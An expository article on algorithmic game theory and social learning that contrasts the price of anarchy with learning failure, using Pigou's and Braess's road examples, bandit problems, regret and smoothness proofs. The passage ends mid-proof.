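# Price of anarchy and learning failure: two ways to measure the cost of self-interested behaviour

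## Two questions about the cost of self-interest

Researchers in algorithmic game theory, a field between computer science and economics, study systems such as road networks, auctions and the internet, where many participants act for their own benefit and nobody directs them all. Economists who work on social learning study how people settle on opinions and choices by watching what others do and how it turns out for them. Researchers in both fields have found that choices which make sense for each person can leave the group worse off than it need be, but they describe the loss differently. Game theorists mostly use the price of anarchy, a ratio that compares the best coordinated outcome with the worst outcome in which selfish participants can settle. Social learning researchers usually ask whether the group ever finds and adopts the better option, and they call it a learning failure when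 all but a few members go on choosing a worse one.

### A crowded road and an untested kettle

Suppose a large number of commuters drive each morning from a suburb to a train station. They can take a long, wide highway, which takes an hour no matter how many cars are on it, or a short, narrow road. The narrow road takes almost no time when empty but slows down as it fills, and it also takes an hour if every commuter uses it. Every driver knows that the narrow road is never slower than the highway, and that it is faster whenever anyone else stays off it. So they all take the narrow road, and the trip takes each of them an hour.

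The drivers could do better if half of them used the highway. Those drivers would still need an hour, but the other half would get through the narrow road in thirty minutes. The average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 45, and nobody's trip would get longer. This split would not last, though, because any driver on the highway could save almost half an hour by switching to the narrow road. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed an example of this kind in 1920, and *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) uses it to introduce selfish routing.

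Suppose a website sells two kettles, one better than the other, and each has one review. By bad luck, the better kettle's buyer disliked it and scored it zero, while the worse kettle's buyer was pleased. Each later customer buys the kettle with the higher average score and reviews it. The worse kettle's average may fall, but the first good review keeps it above zero, so nobody buys the better kettle again and its average stays at zero. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, call this a classic example of how a group that always picks the best-looking option can get permanently stuck with a worse one.

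The drivers have all the information they need, but they slow each other down. Kettles don't get worse when more people buy them, so the customers lose only because no one tests the alternative. The remedies therefore differ. Some drivers have to stay off the narrow road every morning, against their own interest, for as long as people commute. The customers need only enough extra purchases of the neglected kettle to correct its score, and from then on self-interest would lead them to the right one.

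### The terms

An *agent* is anyone who makes a choice, such as a driver or a customer. A self-interested agent picks what is best for itself and ignores the effect on others. It need not be malicious or greedy; the customer who trusts the reviews is self-interested in this sense.

*Social welfare* is the sum of all agents' rewards. Where agents bear costs instead, social cost is the sum of those costs. With 1,000 commuters, the social cost is 1,000 hours when everyone takes the narrow road and 750 hours when they split evenly. The sum is only one possible objective. Roughgarden and Tardos also consider an egalitarian objective, which counts only the highest cost any agent bears. By that standard, the drivers lose nothing by all taking the narrow road, because the slowest trip takes an hour whether they split or not.

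A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is an equilibrium for all the commuters to take the narrow road, because a driver who switched to the highway would still need an hour. The even split is not an equilibrium.

A *planner* is an imagined coordinator who makes everyone's choices to maximise social welfare, using only the information the group has. The planner would send half the drivers to the highway and have some customers buy the badly reviewed kettle.

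An *arm* is one of several options that agents can choose. Nobody knows its average reward in advance, and agents can learn about it only by trying it. The word comes from gambling, where a slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit" and a gambler choosing among several machines faces a multi-armed bandit problem. Each kettle is an arm, and its average reward is the share of buyers it pleases.

*Exploration* means trying an arm to learn about it, as when someone buys the poorly reviewed kettle to see whether the review was fair. *Exploitation* means choosing the arm that looks best now. An agent who only exploits, like the customers who go by the average score, shows *greedy behaviour*.

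Greedy behaviour can miss the best option even when every review is accurate. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which each option always yields the same reward, so one trial reveals its value. Suppose people expect one restaurant to deserve 6 out of 10 and another 5, and everyone reports honestly. The first diner tries the first restaurant and finds that it deserves 5.5. That is still above 5, so every later diner goes there too. The other restaurant may deserve a 9, but nobody will find out, even though no diner made a mistake given what was known at the time.

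Slivkins attributes this to how the risks and benefits of exploration are divided. The person who tries the doubtful restaurant bears the whole risk of a bad dinner, while the many people who come later get most of the benefit of the information. Even diners who think ahead would rather somebody else went first. The same applies, with more at stake, when people choose a doctor or a hospital.

*Collective regret* is the total reward that a whole sequence of agents loses compared with always using the best arm. Slivkins observes that the agents taken together behave like a single algorithm that picks an arm in every round, so the standard yardstick for such algorithms fits them too. For $T$ agents it is

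$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mu^{*}\,T - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\Big],$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm, $a_t$ is the arm that agent $t$ chooses, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that arm's average reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways in which chance might have gone.

Suppose the better kettle pleases 70 percent of its buyers and the worse one 60 percent. If 1,000 customers in a row buy the worse kettle, about 100 fewer of them are pleased than if they had bought the better one. The unlucky start in the story, a bad review for the better kettle and a good one for the worse, has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. It therefore adds 18 to the regret over 1,000 customers and 180 over 10,000.

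The *clairvoyant benchmark* is to choose the best arm every time. Even the planner falls short of it, because no one in the group knows at the outset which arm is best, and the planner has to use some purchases to find out. Some regret is therefore unavoidable. It is worrying when regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of agents, as it does for the kettles. Under a good algorithm, the regret per agent shrinks towards zero as more agents arrive.

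### Payoff and information externalities

An externality is an effect of one person's choice on somebody else. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sorts, and the drivers and the customers differ in which sort they create. With a *payoff externality*, an agent's action directly changes what another agent gets. One more car on the narrow road makes the trip longer for every other driver there, whatever they know or believe. With an *information externality*, an agent's action affects others by changing what they go on to do. A customer who bought the neglected kettle and liked it would not affect the kettles other people already own, but her review might change which one they buy.

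Information externalities can lead to bad choices in more than one way. In the kettle story, every buyer's experience is public, but some information is missing because nobody produced it. Bikhchandani and colleagues mostly study models where each agent starts with some private information, and later agents see what earlier ones chose but not why. In those models, the group may hold enough information to choose correctly and still choose wrongly. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases by what a planner would have to do. A planner who could see all the private information would only need to pool it and exploit, whereas a planner facing unknown arms would also have to explore.

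A single choice can carry both externalities. A long queue outside a restaurant suggests that the food is good, but it also means a long wait. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model of two queues in which newcomers ignore their own information and join the longer one, as long as the difference in length is small. When the difference is large enough, the extra wait outweighs the evidence of quality. They also note that someone who joins a queue cares only about the people already in front, and so has no reason to influence those who come later. Someone who dislikes dining in a crowded room also cares about later arrivals, and may have a reason to deter them.

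### "Regret" and "learning" in the two literatures

"Regret" has different meanings in work on the price of anarchy and work on learning failure. In repeated games, a player's *individual regret* is how much worse they did than if they had always played the fixed strategy that was best in hindsight. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) defines a regret-minimising method as one that does almost as well, on average, as always playing any single fixed strategy, whatever the other players do.

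Individual regret can be zero even when the group's regret is not. Suppose the commuters all take the narrow road every day for a year. Any one of them would also have spent an hour a day on the highway, so each driver's individual regret is zero. Yet the group has spent an average of 15 minutes per driver per day more than it had to. The kettle buyer makes only one purchase, so she has no series of choices to look back on, and the loss appears only in the total across the whole line of customers.

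In game theory, "learning" usually refers to players who play the same game repeatedly and adjust their play. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012), for instance, considers advertisers who learn suitable bids over time, without requiring that their bids ever settle. The open question in such work is often whether play reaches an equilibrium, and game theorists tend to treat this separately from how bad the equilibria are. Roughgarden covers the two questions in separate parts of *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory*. In their chapter, Roughgarden and Tardos largely set aside whether players reach equilibrium, though they grant that a bound on the inefficiency of equilibria means much more if one expects players to reach one.

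Bikhchandani and colleagues define social learning as updating beliefs after observing other people's actions, observing the consequences of those actions, or talking with those people. The beliefs concern a fact about the world, such as which kettle is better. A group can therefore converge on a choice without learning the relevant fact. The kettle buyers immediately settle on the same choice, and given the evidence they have, none of them expects to gain by changing it. The group has converged, but the outcome is a learning failure.

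### Where the contrast appears

Banihashem and colleagues (2023) present both ways of judging a group in a short paragraph headed "Framing". They say that their work, like much of algorithmic game theory, concerns "the influence of self-interested behavior on the overall welfare of the system". They then focus on how such behaviour can cause learning failures, which they call "a typical framing in the literature on social learning". They also place the work within research on bandits, as a study of how greedy algorithms fail.

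The paragraph does not contain the term "price of anarchy", either in the version of *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior* that Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS or in the revision of November 2023. The revision adds that the main aim is to analyse how a system of agents learns, rather than to design an algorithm or a mechanism. The authors express no preference for either measure, and they present the concern with welfare as one they share with game theorists. Comparing the price of anarchy with learning failure, as two measures of one kind of loss, goes beyond their text.

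The paragraph also does not describe a dispute between schools, since Aleksandrs Slivkins, one of its four authors, covers both sides in a single textbook. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) has one chapter on bandits and games and another on bandits and incentives. The 2026 paper by Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins also starts from misaligned incentives and ends by calculating regret for the whole population. Its examples include shoppers on a marketplace and people who share their experiences of using an AI system.

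The type of problem does not determine which measure to use. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025), for example, gives a price of anarchy for players who choose among arms, lose out when several pick the same one, and explore too little. In the worst case, every player sticks to a single arm from the start, so they collide as often as possible and learn almost nothing about the other arms.

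## The price of anarchy as a ratio

The commuters' average trip takes 60 minutes at equilibrium and 45 under the best split, so their price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. For any game $G$ in which agents bear costs, the definition is

$$\text{PoA}(G)=\frac{\max_{s\in E(G)} C(s)}{\min_{s} C(s)},$$

where $s$ is a set of choices, one for each agent, $C(s)$ is its social cost, and $E(G)$ contains the equilibria of the game. The numerator is the cost of the worst equilibrium, and the denominator is the lowest cost a planner could reach. In games with rewards, the planner's welfare goes on top and the welfare of the worst equilibrium underneath, which keeps the ratio at 1 or more. Some authors turn that fraction over and report numbers below 1.

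Theorists usually prove a bound for a whole class of games, such as all road networks in which delays rise linearly with traffic. The price of anarchy of a class is the largest ratio that any game in it can reach, so it is a worst case over both the games and the equilibria of each game. The bound holds for every game in the class, but the loss in a typical game may be far smaller.

The ratio also depends on the objective. Under the egalitarian objective, which counts only the longest trip, the commuters' ratio is 1. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, argue that the right objective depends on which comparisons between people a planner is willing to make. Adding up savings makes sense if an hour, or a franc, means the same for every traveller. If each traveller's costs have their own unit and their own zero, only a product of everyone's savings ranks the outcomes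 consistently. In a model of Zurich's road network, the same tolls looked substantially more or less efficient depending on the objective. They also object that adding a constant to every cost changes the usual ratio, even though it changes nobody's behaviour.

The price of anarchy also depends on the definition of equilibrium. A looser definition admits more outcomes, so the worst outcome is at least as bad as under a stricter one.

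### From "coordination ratio" to "price of anarchy"

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed the ratio in *Worst-case equilibria* for systems whose users share a resource without cooperating, with the internet as their main example. Computer scientists already used similar ratios to measure the loss from other limitations. They compared the solution an approximation algorithm finds in reasonable time with the true optimum to measure the loss from limited computing power. For online algorithms, which have to act before all their input has arrived, they measured the loss from missing information. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a ratio that would measure the loss from a lack of coordination.

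Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best Nash equilibrium. The journal version of the paper, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), explains why it uses the worst one instead. Work on the best equilibrium aims to bring players close to the optimum through implicit coordination, while the paper aims to measure what a system loses without any coordination.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied agents who each send some traffic over one of several identical links, where the delay on a link equals the total traffic on it. Suppose there are two links and two agents with one unit of traffic each. If both agents choose by tossing a coin, neither can gain by choosing differently, because the other agent is equally likely to be on either link. Half the time they pick different links, and the busiest link carries 1 unit. Otherwise they pick the same link, which carries 2. The busiest link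 carries 1.5 units on average and the optimum is 1, so the ratio is 3/2. They proved that two identical links never produce a higher ratio, however many agents there are and however much traffic each one has.

The price of anarchy depends on which equilibria are allowed and which objective is used. In this small game, if the agents do not randomise, they use different links in every equilibrium, and the ratio is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou use the load on the busiest link as the objective. When $m$ agents with one unit each choose at random among $m$ links, that load grows slowly but without limit as $m$ grows, while the average agent's delay stays below twice the optimum.

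The 1999 paper called the measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in a 2001 paper on algorithms, games and the internet, and other researchers soon adopted it. By 2009 the older term had faded from the literature, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou switched to the new one.

### Pigou's example in full

Let all the commuters together make up one unit of traffic, and measure time in hours. A share $x$ of them takes the narrow road, which then takes $x$ hours. The rest take the highway, which always takes 1. The social cost is

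$$C(x) = x\cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2.$$

The narrow road is faster whenever $x$ is below 1, so the only equilibrium is $x=1$, where the cost is 1. The slope of $C$ is $2x-1$, so the cost is lowest at $x=1/2$, where it is 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Drivers overfill the narrow road because they ignore the delay they impose on others. One more car spends $x$ hours there and slows the share $x$ of drivers already on the road, which adds another $x$ to the total. Its full addition to the social cost, the *marginal cost* of the road, is therefore $2x$. An extra car on the highway adds 1. A planner fills the narrow road until $2x=1$, while drivers fill it until $x=1$. Roughgarden (2002) explains in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that, for networks in general and under mild conditions on the delays, the best routing is the equilibrium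 that drivers would reach if they faced marginal costs instead of delays.

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause others. At the best split, each car on the narrow road delays the other drivers by half an hour in total, so the authority charges every user of that road the equivalent of half an hour. With half the traffic on it, a driver there spends 30 minutes and pays a toll worth another 30, while a driver on the highway spends 60 minutes. If all drivers put the same value on an hour, nobody gains by switching, and the average trip falls to 45 minutes. But time and toll together still come to one hour for every driver, as before the toll. The whole gain is in the revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per commuter, so drivers benefit only if the authority gives it back or spends it on them. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007)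 point out that, under the delay formula traffic engineers commonly use, such tolls also fail to reduce drivers' combined burden of time and money if the authority keeps the revenue.

### Why 4/3 is the limit for affine delays

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that under two conditions no network, whatever its shape or number of origins and destinations, has a higher price of anarchy than the two-road example. Each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic, and the delay on each road must be affine, meaning that it has the form $ax+b$, where $x$ is the traffic on the road and neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. When each driver is negligible, all the equilibria of a network have the same social cost, so the worst case is taken only over networks.

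Their proof builds the planner's routing in two halves. In a network with one origin and one destination, $r$ units of traffic each take time $L$ at equilibrium, so the social cost is $rL$. A road with delay $ax+b$ at traffic $x$ has marginal cost $2ax+b$. If the equilibrium traffic on every road is halved, each road's marginal cost becomes $ax+b$, which is its delay at the full equilibrium. Drivers at equilibrium use only the quickest routes, so the halved traffic uses only the routes with the lowest marginal cost and is therefore the best way to route half the drivers.

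This first half costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because on each road $a(x/2)^2+b(x/2)$ is at least a quarter of $ax^2+bx$. The planner then has to add the other half of the drivers. Marginal costs never fall as traffic increases, so each extra unit adds at least $L$, even if the planner reroutes the drivers already on the road, and the second half adds at least $rL/2$. Together the two halves cost at least $\tfrac14 rL+\tfrac12 rL=\tfrac34 rL$, so the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum. Both bounds are exact in Pigou's example, where the first half of the traffic takes the narrow road at a cost of 1/4 and the second half takes the highway at a cost of 1/2.

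A network devised by the mathematician Dietrich Braess reaches the same limit. Drivers choose between two routes, each made up of one road that takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using it. They split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. Adding an instant link between the midpoints of the routes leads every driver to take both $x$-hour roads, which lengthens every trip to two hours. The best routing still takes an hour and a half, so the ratio is again 4/3.

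The bound does depend on the straight line. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's example takes $x^p$ hours instead of $x$, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs abruptly. The drivers still all take it, and they still need an hour. But a planner can now put most of them on it at little delay by keeping a minority off. With $p=10$, the best plan sends about 79 percent of the cars down the narrow road and brings the average trip to 17 minutes. In general, the ratio is

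$$\frac{1}{1-p\,(p+1)^{-(p+1)/p}},$$

which is about 1.63 for $p=2$, 2.15 for $p=4$ and 3.5 for $p=10$, and it grows without limit as $p$ rises.

Roughgarden showed that these are also the worst cases among networks whose delays are polynomials of degree at most $p$ with nonnegative coefficients. More generally, if a class of delay functions includes the constant functions, a network of two parallel roads is enough to produce the worst ratio for that class. In complicated networks, as in Pigou's, selfish drivers cause unnecessary delay by crowding a route that would be useful if fewer of them took it.

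In Pigou's network, the narrow road takes no time when empty and the highway takes an hour, but few people choose between routes that differ so much. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), drivers consider only routes whose times on empty roads are similar. Pigou's network is then no longer the worst case, and the limit on the ratio depends on the layout of the roads. The limit also depends on the assumption that there are many small drivers. If there are only a few players and each must send all its traffic along one route, the limit for affine delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2.

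### Twice as much traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos also found a bound that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. As long as delays never fall when traffic rises, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend on the same roads if a planner chose the best routes for them.

To prove it, they suppose that no road is ever faster than it is at equilibrium, even when it is empty. Every route then takes at least as long as an equilibrium trip between the same two places, so however the planner routes twice as many drivers, their total travel time is at least twice the equilibrium total. This assumption overstates the planner's true total, but on each road by at most the total time the equilibrium drivers spend there. Over the whole network, the overstatement is at most the equilibrium total, so the planner's true total is at least the equilibrium total.

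In the steep version of Pigou's example, a planner with two units of traffic sends one along the highway, for a total travel time of 1, and routes the other as before. The combined time is about 1.28 when $p=10$ and approaches 1, the total for one unit of selfish drivers, as $p$ grows. A factor smaller than two therefore wouldn't work in general. A more general version of the result covers smaller increases in traffic. For example, selfish drivers need at most twice the total time that a planner would need for 50% more drivers.

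These comparisons do not bound the price of anarchy, because the two sides carry different amounts of traffic. Selfish drivers on the steep road still take three and a half times as long as necessary. The theorem shows instead that extra capacity can substitute for control over routes, since selfish routing does no more harm than doubling the traffic.

### The best equilibrium, near-equilibria and uncertain players

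Many games have several equilibria with different costs, unlike routing with many small drivers. The *price of stability* compares the optimum with the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Suppose two colleagues each choose a messaging app, and what each of them gains depends on both choices:

| | Second colleague: new app | Second colleague: old app |
|---|---|---|
| First colleague: new app | 3 each | 0 each |
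| First colleague: old app | 0 each | 1 each |

If both colleagues use the new app, their total reward is 6, and if both use the old one, it is 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a colleague who switched alone would have nobody to talk to. The best possible total is 6, so the price of anarchy is 6/2, or 3, and the price of stability is 6/6, or 1. In a third equilibrium, each colleague picks the new app with probability 1/4, and the expected total is 1.5. Including this equilibrium raises the price of anarchy to 6/1.5, or 4.

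The gap between 3 and 1 shows how much someone could achieve just by proposing an outcome. A manager who suggested the new app on the first day would not have to enforce it. In Pigou's example a suggestion would not help, because the only equilibrium is the bad one and the price of stability is also 4/3. The colleagues on the old app have not suffered a learning failure, since both may know that the new app is better.

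Even when the only equilibrium is bad, suggestions can improve the outcome if people tolerate a small loss. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study drivers who accept any route that is at most slightly slower than the fastest. If ten copies of Pigou's network are placed in a row, selfish drivers take the narrow road every time and need ten hours. A navigation app could instead send each driver onto the highway for one of the ten stretches, with a different tenth of the drivers on the highway at each stretch. The narrow roads then carry nine tenths of the traffic, and each trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who ignored the app would need 9 hours, so following it makes each trip about 1 percent longer than ignoring it, but 9 percent shorter than when everyone drives selfishly. Tolerance can also raise the social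 cost. For affine delays, Cheng and Jiang show that a tolerance of 1 percent can change the social cost by roughly 10 percent at most in either direction.

Unlike in the games so far, players often know only their own circumstances, which game theorists call their *type*, and not everyone else's. In a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, each player does what is best on average, given its own type and the probabilities of the other players' types. The Bayes–Nash price of anarchy is the average social cost of the worst such equilibrium divided by the average cost under a planner who knows all the types. It is a standard tool for analysing auctions, where bidders know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to their rivals.

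In an example with two drivers, Ann commutes every day and Bob works from home on a random half of the days, without Ann knowing which. The narrow road takes 20 minutes for one car and 80 minutes for each if both use it. The highway always takes 40 minutes. If Ann knew Bob's plans, and neither driver chose roads at random, their self-interested choices would give the lowest possible average total travel time. On days when both travelled, one would take each road, for a total of 60 minutes, and on the other days Ann would take the narrow road, for a total of 20. The average is 40 minutes.

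But suppose Bob takes the narrow road whenever he travels. That road would take Ann 20 minutes on half the days and 80 on the other half, an average of 50, so she does better on the highway. Bob then has no reason to leave the narrow road. The total is 60 minutes when Bob travels and 40 when he does not, an average of 50, so the Bayes–Nash price of anarchy is 50/40, or 1.25. The loss occurs only on days when Bob does not travel, because Ann takes the highway without knowing that the narrow road is empty.

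### Measurements on real roads

Youn and colleagues estimated the ratio for one trip each in Boston, London and New York. They took the main roads from Google Maps (246 road segments for Boston) and calculated delays with the engineers' standard formula, in which the extra delay grows with a power of the traffic. The exponent, fitted to data, was 10. They then computed the equilibrium and the best routing for each trip at many volumes of traffic. From Harvard Square to Boston Common, the ratio peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. It peaked at 1.24 for the London trip and 1.28 for the New York trip.

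The 4/3 limit applies only to affine delays, so it is the wrong comparison for a ratio of 1.30. For delays that grow with the tenth power of traffic, the limit is about 3.5, and all three cities are far below it. Boston drivers spend 30 percent more time travelling than they would at the optimum, so they waste about 23 percent of their travel time, not the 30 percent that Youn and colleagues state. These figures come from simulations in which all the traffic in each city travels between the same two points. In the same model, closing any one of six Boston road segments would shorten the equilibrium trip, as removing the link does in Braess's network.

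*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses recorded trips to bound the price of anarchy. The data come from 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. In total, their morning trips to school took 1.34 times as long as Google's route service gave for the same trips without traffic. No planner could make the trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the price of anarchy is at most 1.34, provided that the students' traffic is roughly an equilibrium.

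There is some support for that condition. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94 percent also kept to the same route. But many could have arrived sooner. Among students with the same school, neighbourhood and departure time, those who were not the fastest took a median of 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer than the one who was. The average trip took about 29 minutes.

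Monnot and colleagues compare their figure with 2.15, the worst case when delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, as in another common version of the engineers' formula. They calculate that if Singapore's trips took 2.15 times as long as on empty roads, its commuters and students would lose over 730,000 more hours a day. However, the comparison makes the roads look better than they are, because more than half of the students took buses or trains. The ratio was 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars, and the ratio for cars is much closer to 2.15. Even that ratio is only an upper limit on the price of anarchy, because it includes congestion that no planner could remove.

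The ceiling also depends on how one defines an ideal trip. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, gave 1.22 overall and 1.94 for cars. It also compared the trips with Google's times for heavy traffic, which gave 1.11 overall and 1.40 for cars. Monnot and colleagues cite other researchers' estimate, derived from road speeds and capacities, of about 1.5 for part of the road network of Eastern Massachusetts.

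All such figures depend heavily on the amount of traffic. According to the empirical work summarised by Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, the ratio rises and falls with sharp kinks as demand grows, stays far below the worst-case bounds, and returns to 1 when roads are heavily congested. They prove that with affine delays the ratio is highest at levels of demand where the set of routes drivers use changes. In Pigou's example, the ratio is 1 with up to half a unit of traffic, because even a planner would put everyone on the narrow road. It climbs to 4/3 at one unit, when drivers begin to use the highway, then falls to 1.14 at two units and 1.03 at ten. The ratio does not return to 1 in every network, though. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, found networks with only three links where it stays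 a fixed distance above 1 at every level of traffic.

The price of anarchy can be near 1 even when traffic is barely moving, because the roads may be so full that even a planner could do little about it. Monnot and colleagues object that the measure takes the number of cars as given, so a gridlocked city can score perfectly. They prefer to compare real trips with trips on empty roads. They call this ratio the "stress of catastrophe", and it gets worse as more people decide to drive.

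## What the ratio says when players learn

A price-of-anarchy bound limits how inefficient an equilibrium can be, but players may never reach one. Roughgarden (2015) gives several reasons in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. A game can have many equilibria, and the players may fail to agree on one. Finding an equilibrium can take more computation than is feasible. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

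*Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) replaces the equilibrium assumption with a weaker one, that each player keeps its regret low, by whatever method, over repeated play of the same game. The *price of total anarchy* is the highest average social cost that such play can produce, divided by the optimal social cost. Players have no regret at a Nash equilibrium, so this ratio is never below the ordinary price of anarchy. In many games the two are equal.

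### Individual regret

Let $C_i$ be player $i$'s cost, $s^t$ everyone's choices on day $t$, and $s^t_{-i}$ the choices of everyone except $i$. The player's average individual regret over $T$ days is

$$R_i(T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_i(s^t)-\min_{x}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_i(x,s^t_{-i}).$$

The first term is the player's average daily cost, and the second is what that average would have been if the player had always made the best fixed choice $x$ and everyone else had acted the same. A player has *vanishing regret* if $R_i(T)$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows.

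Simple methods achieve this whatever the other players do. The best known is multiplicative weights update, in which a player gives every option a weight. At the end of each day, the player multiplies each weight by $(1-\varepsilon)^{c}$, where $c$ is what that option cost, or would have cost, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number called the learning rate. The next day, the player picks an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Options that keep costing more than the others become less likely to be picked, but their probability never reaches zero.

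How fast a player's average regret shrinks depends on what the player observes. According to *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, a player can keep total regret over $T$ days to at most the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if it learns what every option would have paid, and $T^{2/3}$ if it learns only the result of its own choice. Ignoring constant factors, these bounds give an average regret over 10,000 days of 0.01 a day in the first case and about 0.05 in the second.

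Players can have low regret even if play never settles down. In an example from Blum and colleagues, three souvenir sellers rotate through three spots: two squares with ten tourists each and a quiet corner with one. Each seller averages 7 sales a day. A seller who stayed on one square would have it to herself one day in three and split its tourists with another seller on the other two, averaging 6.67, so nobody regrets rotating. The rotation can therefore go on forever, even though no single day is an equilibrium, because whoever is in the corner could sell five souvenirs that day instead of one by moving to a square.

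### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Take the record of many days' play and draw one day from it at random. This gives a probability distribution $\sigma$ over outcomes. If nobody has regret, then for every player $i$ and every fixed choice $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(s)]\le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[C_i(x,s_{-i})].$$

A distribution over the players' joint choices is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player could lower its average cost by committing to one choice before the draw. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but so are many other distributions.

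Roughgarden gives an example that amounts to four drivers choosing among six numbered roads, where the delay on a road, in minutes, is the number of cars on it. On half the days the drivers use only the odd roads, and on the other half only the even ones. Each day two drivers share a road and the other two drive alone, and the pair that shares changes from day to day. Each driver is delayed 2 minutes half the time and 1 minute the other half, an average of 1.5. A driver who always took road 1 would meet one other car on average on odd-road days and none on even-road days, so the average delay would also be 1.5 minutes. So nobody has regret, although three roads are empty every day and the drivers could all be travelling alone.

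Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (2017), proved that players with vanishing regret can produce any coarse correlated equilibrium. The players follow an agreed sequence in which each outcome appears as often as it does in the equilibrium, and if anyone deviates, the rest switch permanently to an ordinary regret-minimising method. The worst that such players can do is therefore the worst coarse correlated equilibrium.

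### The smoothness argument

Roughgarden noticed that many proofs of price-of-anarchy bounds have the same form, and that this form does not really depend on equilibrium. He calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-*smooth* if, for any pair of outcomes $s$ and $o$,

$$\sum_i C_i(o_i,s_{-i})\le \lambda\,C(o)+\mu\,C(s),$$

where $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ is below 1. On the left, each player in turn switches alone from its choice in $s$ to its choice in $o$ while the others stay put, and we add up what the switchers would pay. When $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are small, other players cannot do much to spoil anyone's part of a good plan.

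Now let $s$ be a Nash equilibrium and $o$ the optimum. Then

$$C(s)=\sum_i C_i(s)\le\sum_i C_i(o_i,s_{-i})\le\lambda\,C(o)+\mu\,C(s).$$

The equality is the definition of social cost. The first inequality holds because nobody at an equilibrium gains by switching alone, and the second is smoothness. Moving $\mu\,C(s)$ to the left and dividing by $1-\mu$ gives

$$C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(o).$$

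Equilibrium enters this proof only once, to rule out a gain from switching to one particular choice, $o_i$. Regret is about the same kind of switch. Let $\delta_i^t$ be the amount by which player $i$'s cost on day $t$ exceeds what it would have paid by choosing $o_i$, an amount that may be negative. Smoothness holds for every outcome, equilibrium or not, so on each day

$$C(s^t)=\sum_i C_i(o_i,s^t_{-i})+\sum_i\delta_i^t\le\lambda\,C(o)+\mu\,C(s^t)+\sum_i\delta_i^t.$$

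Average this over the $T$ days. Always choosing $o_i$ is one of the fixed choices that $R_i(T)$ compares with, so the average of $\delta_i^t$ is at most $R_i(T)$, and

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(s^t)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(o)+\frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i(T).$$

As the regrets approach zero, the last term does too, and the equilibrium bound applies to the average day. Blum and colleagues had proved similar results for individual games. Roughgarden's version, first presented in 2009, covers every smooth game and makes no assumption about how the players keep their regret low.

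### Affine delays with whole cars

Suppose that a few drivers each send one car along one route, and that every road has an affine delay $ax+b$, with $a$ and $b$ at least zero and $x$ the number of cars. Take a road that carries $z$ cars now and $y$ cars in the optimum. When each driver in turn switches to its optimal route, $y$ of them use this road, and each finds at most $z+1$ cars there, counting its own. Together they pay at most $y\,(a(z+1)+b)$ on it. The proof then rests on an inequality that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found for whole numbers:

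$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac{5}{3}y^2+\tfrac{1}{3}z^2.$$

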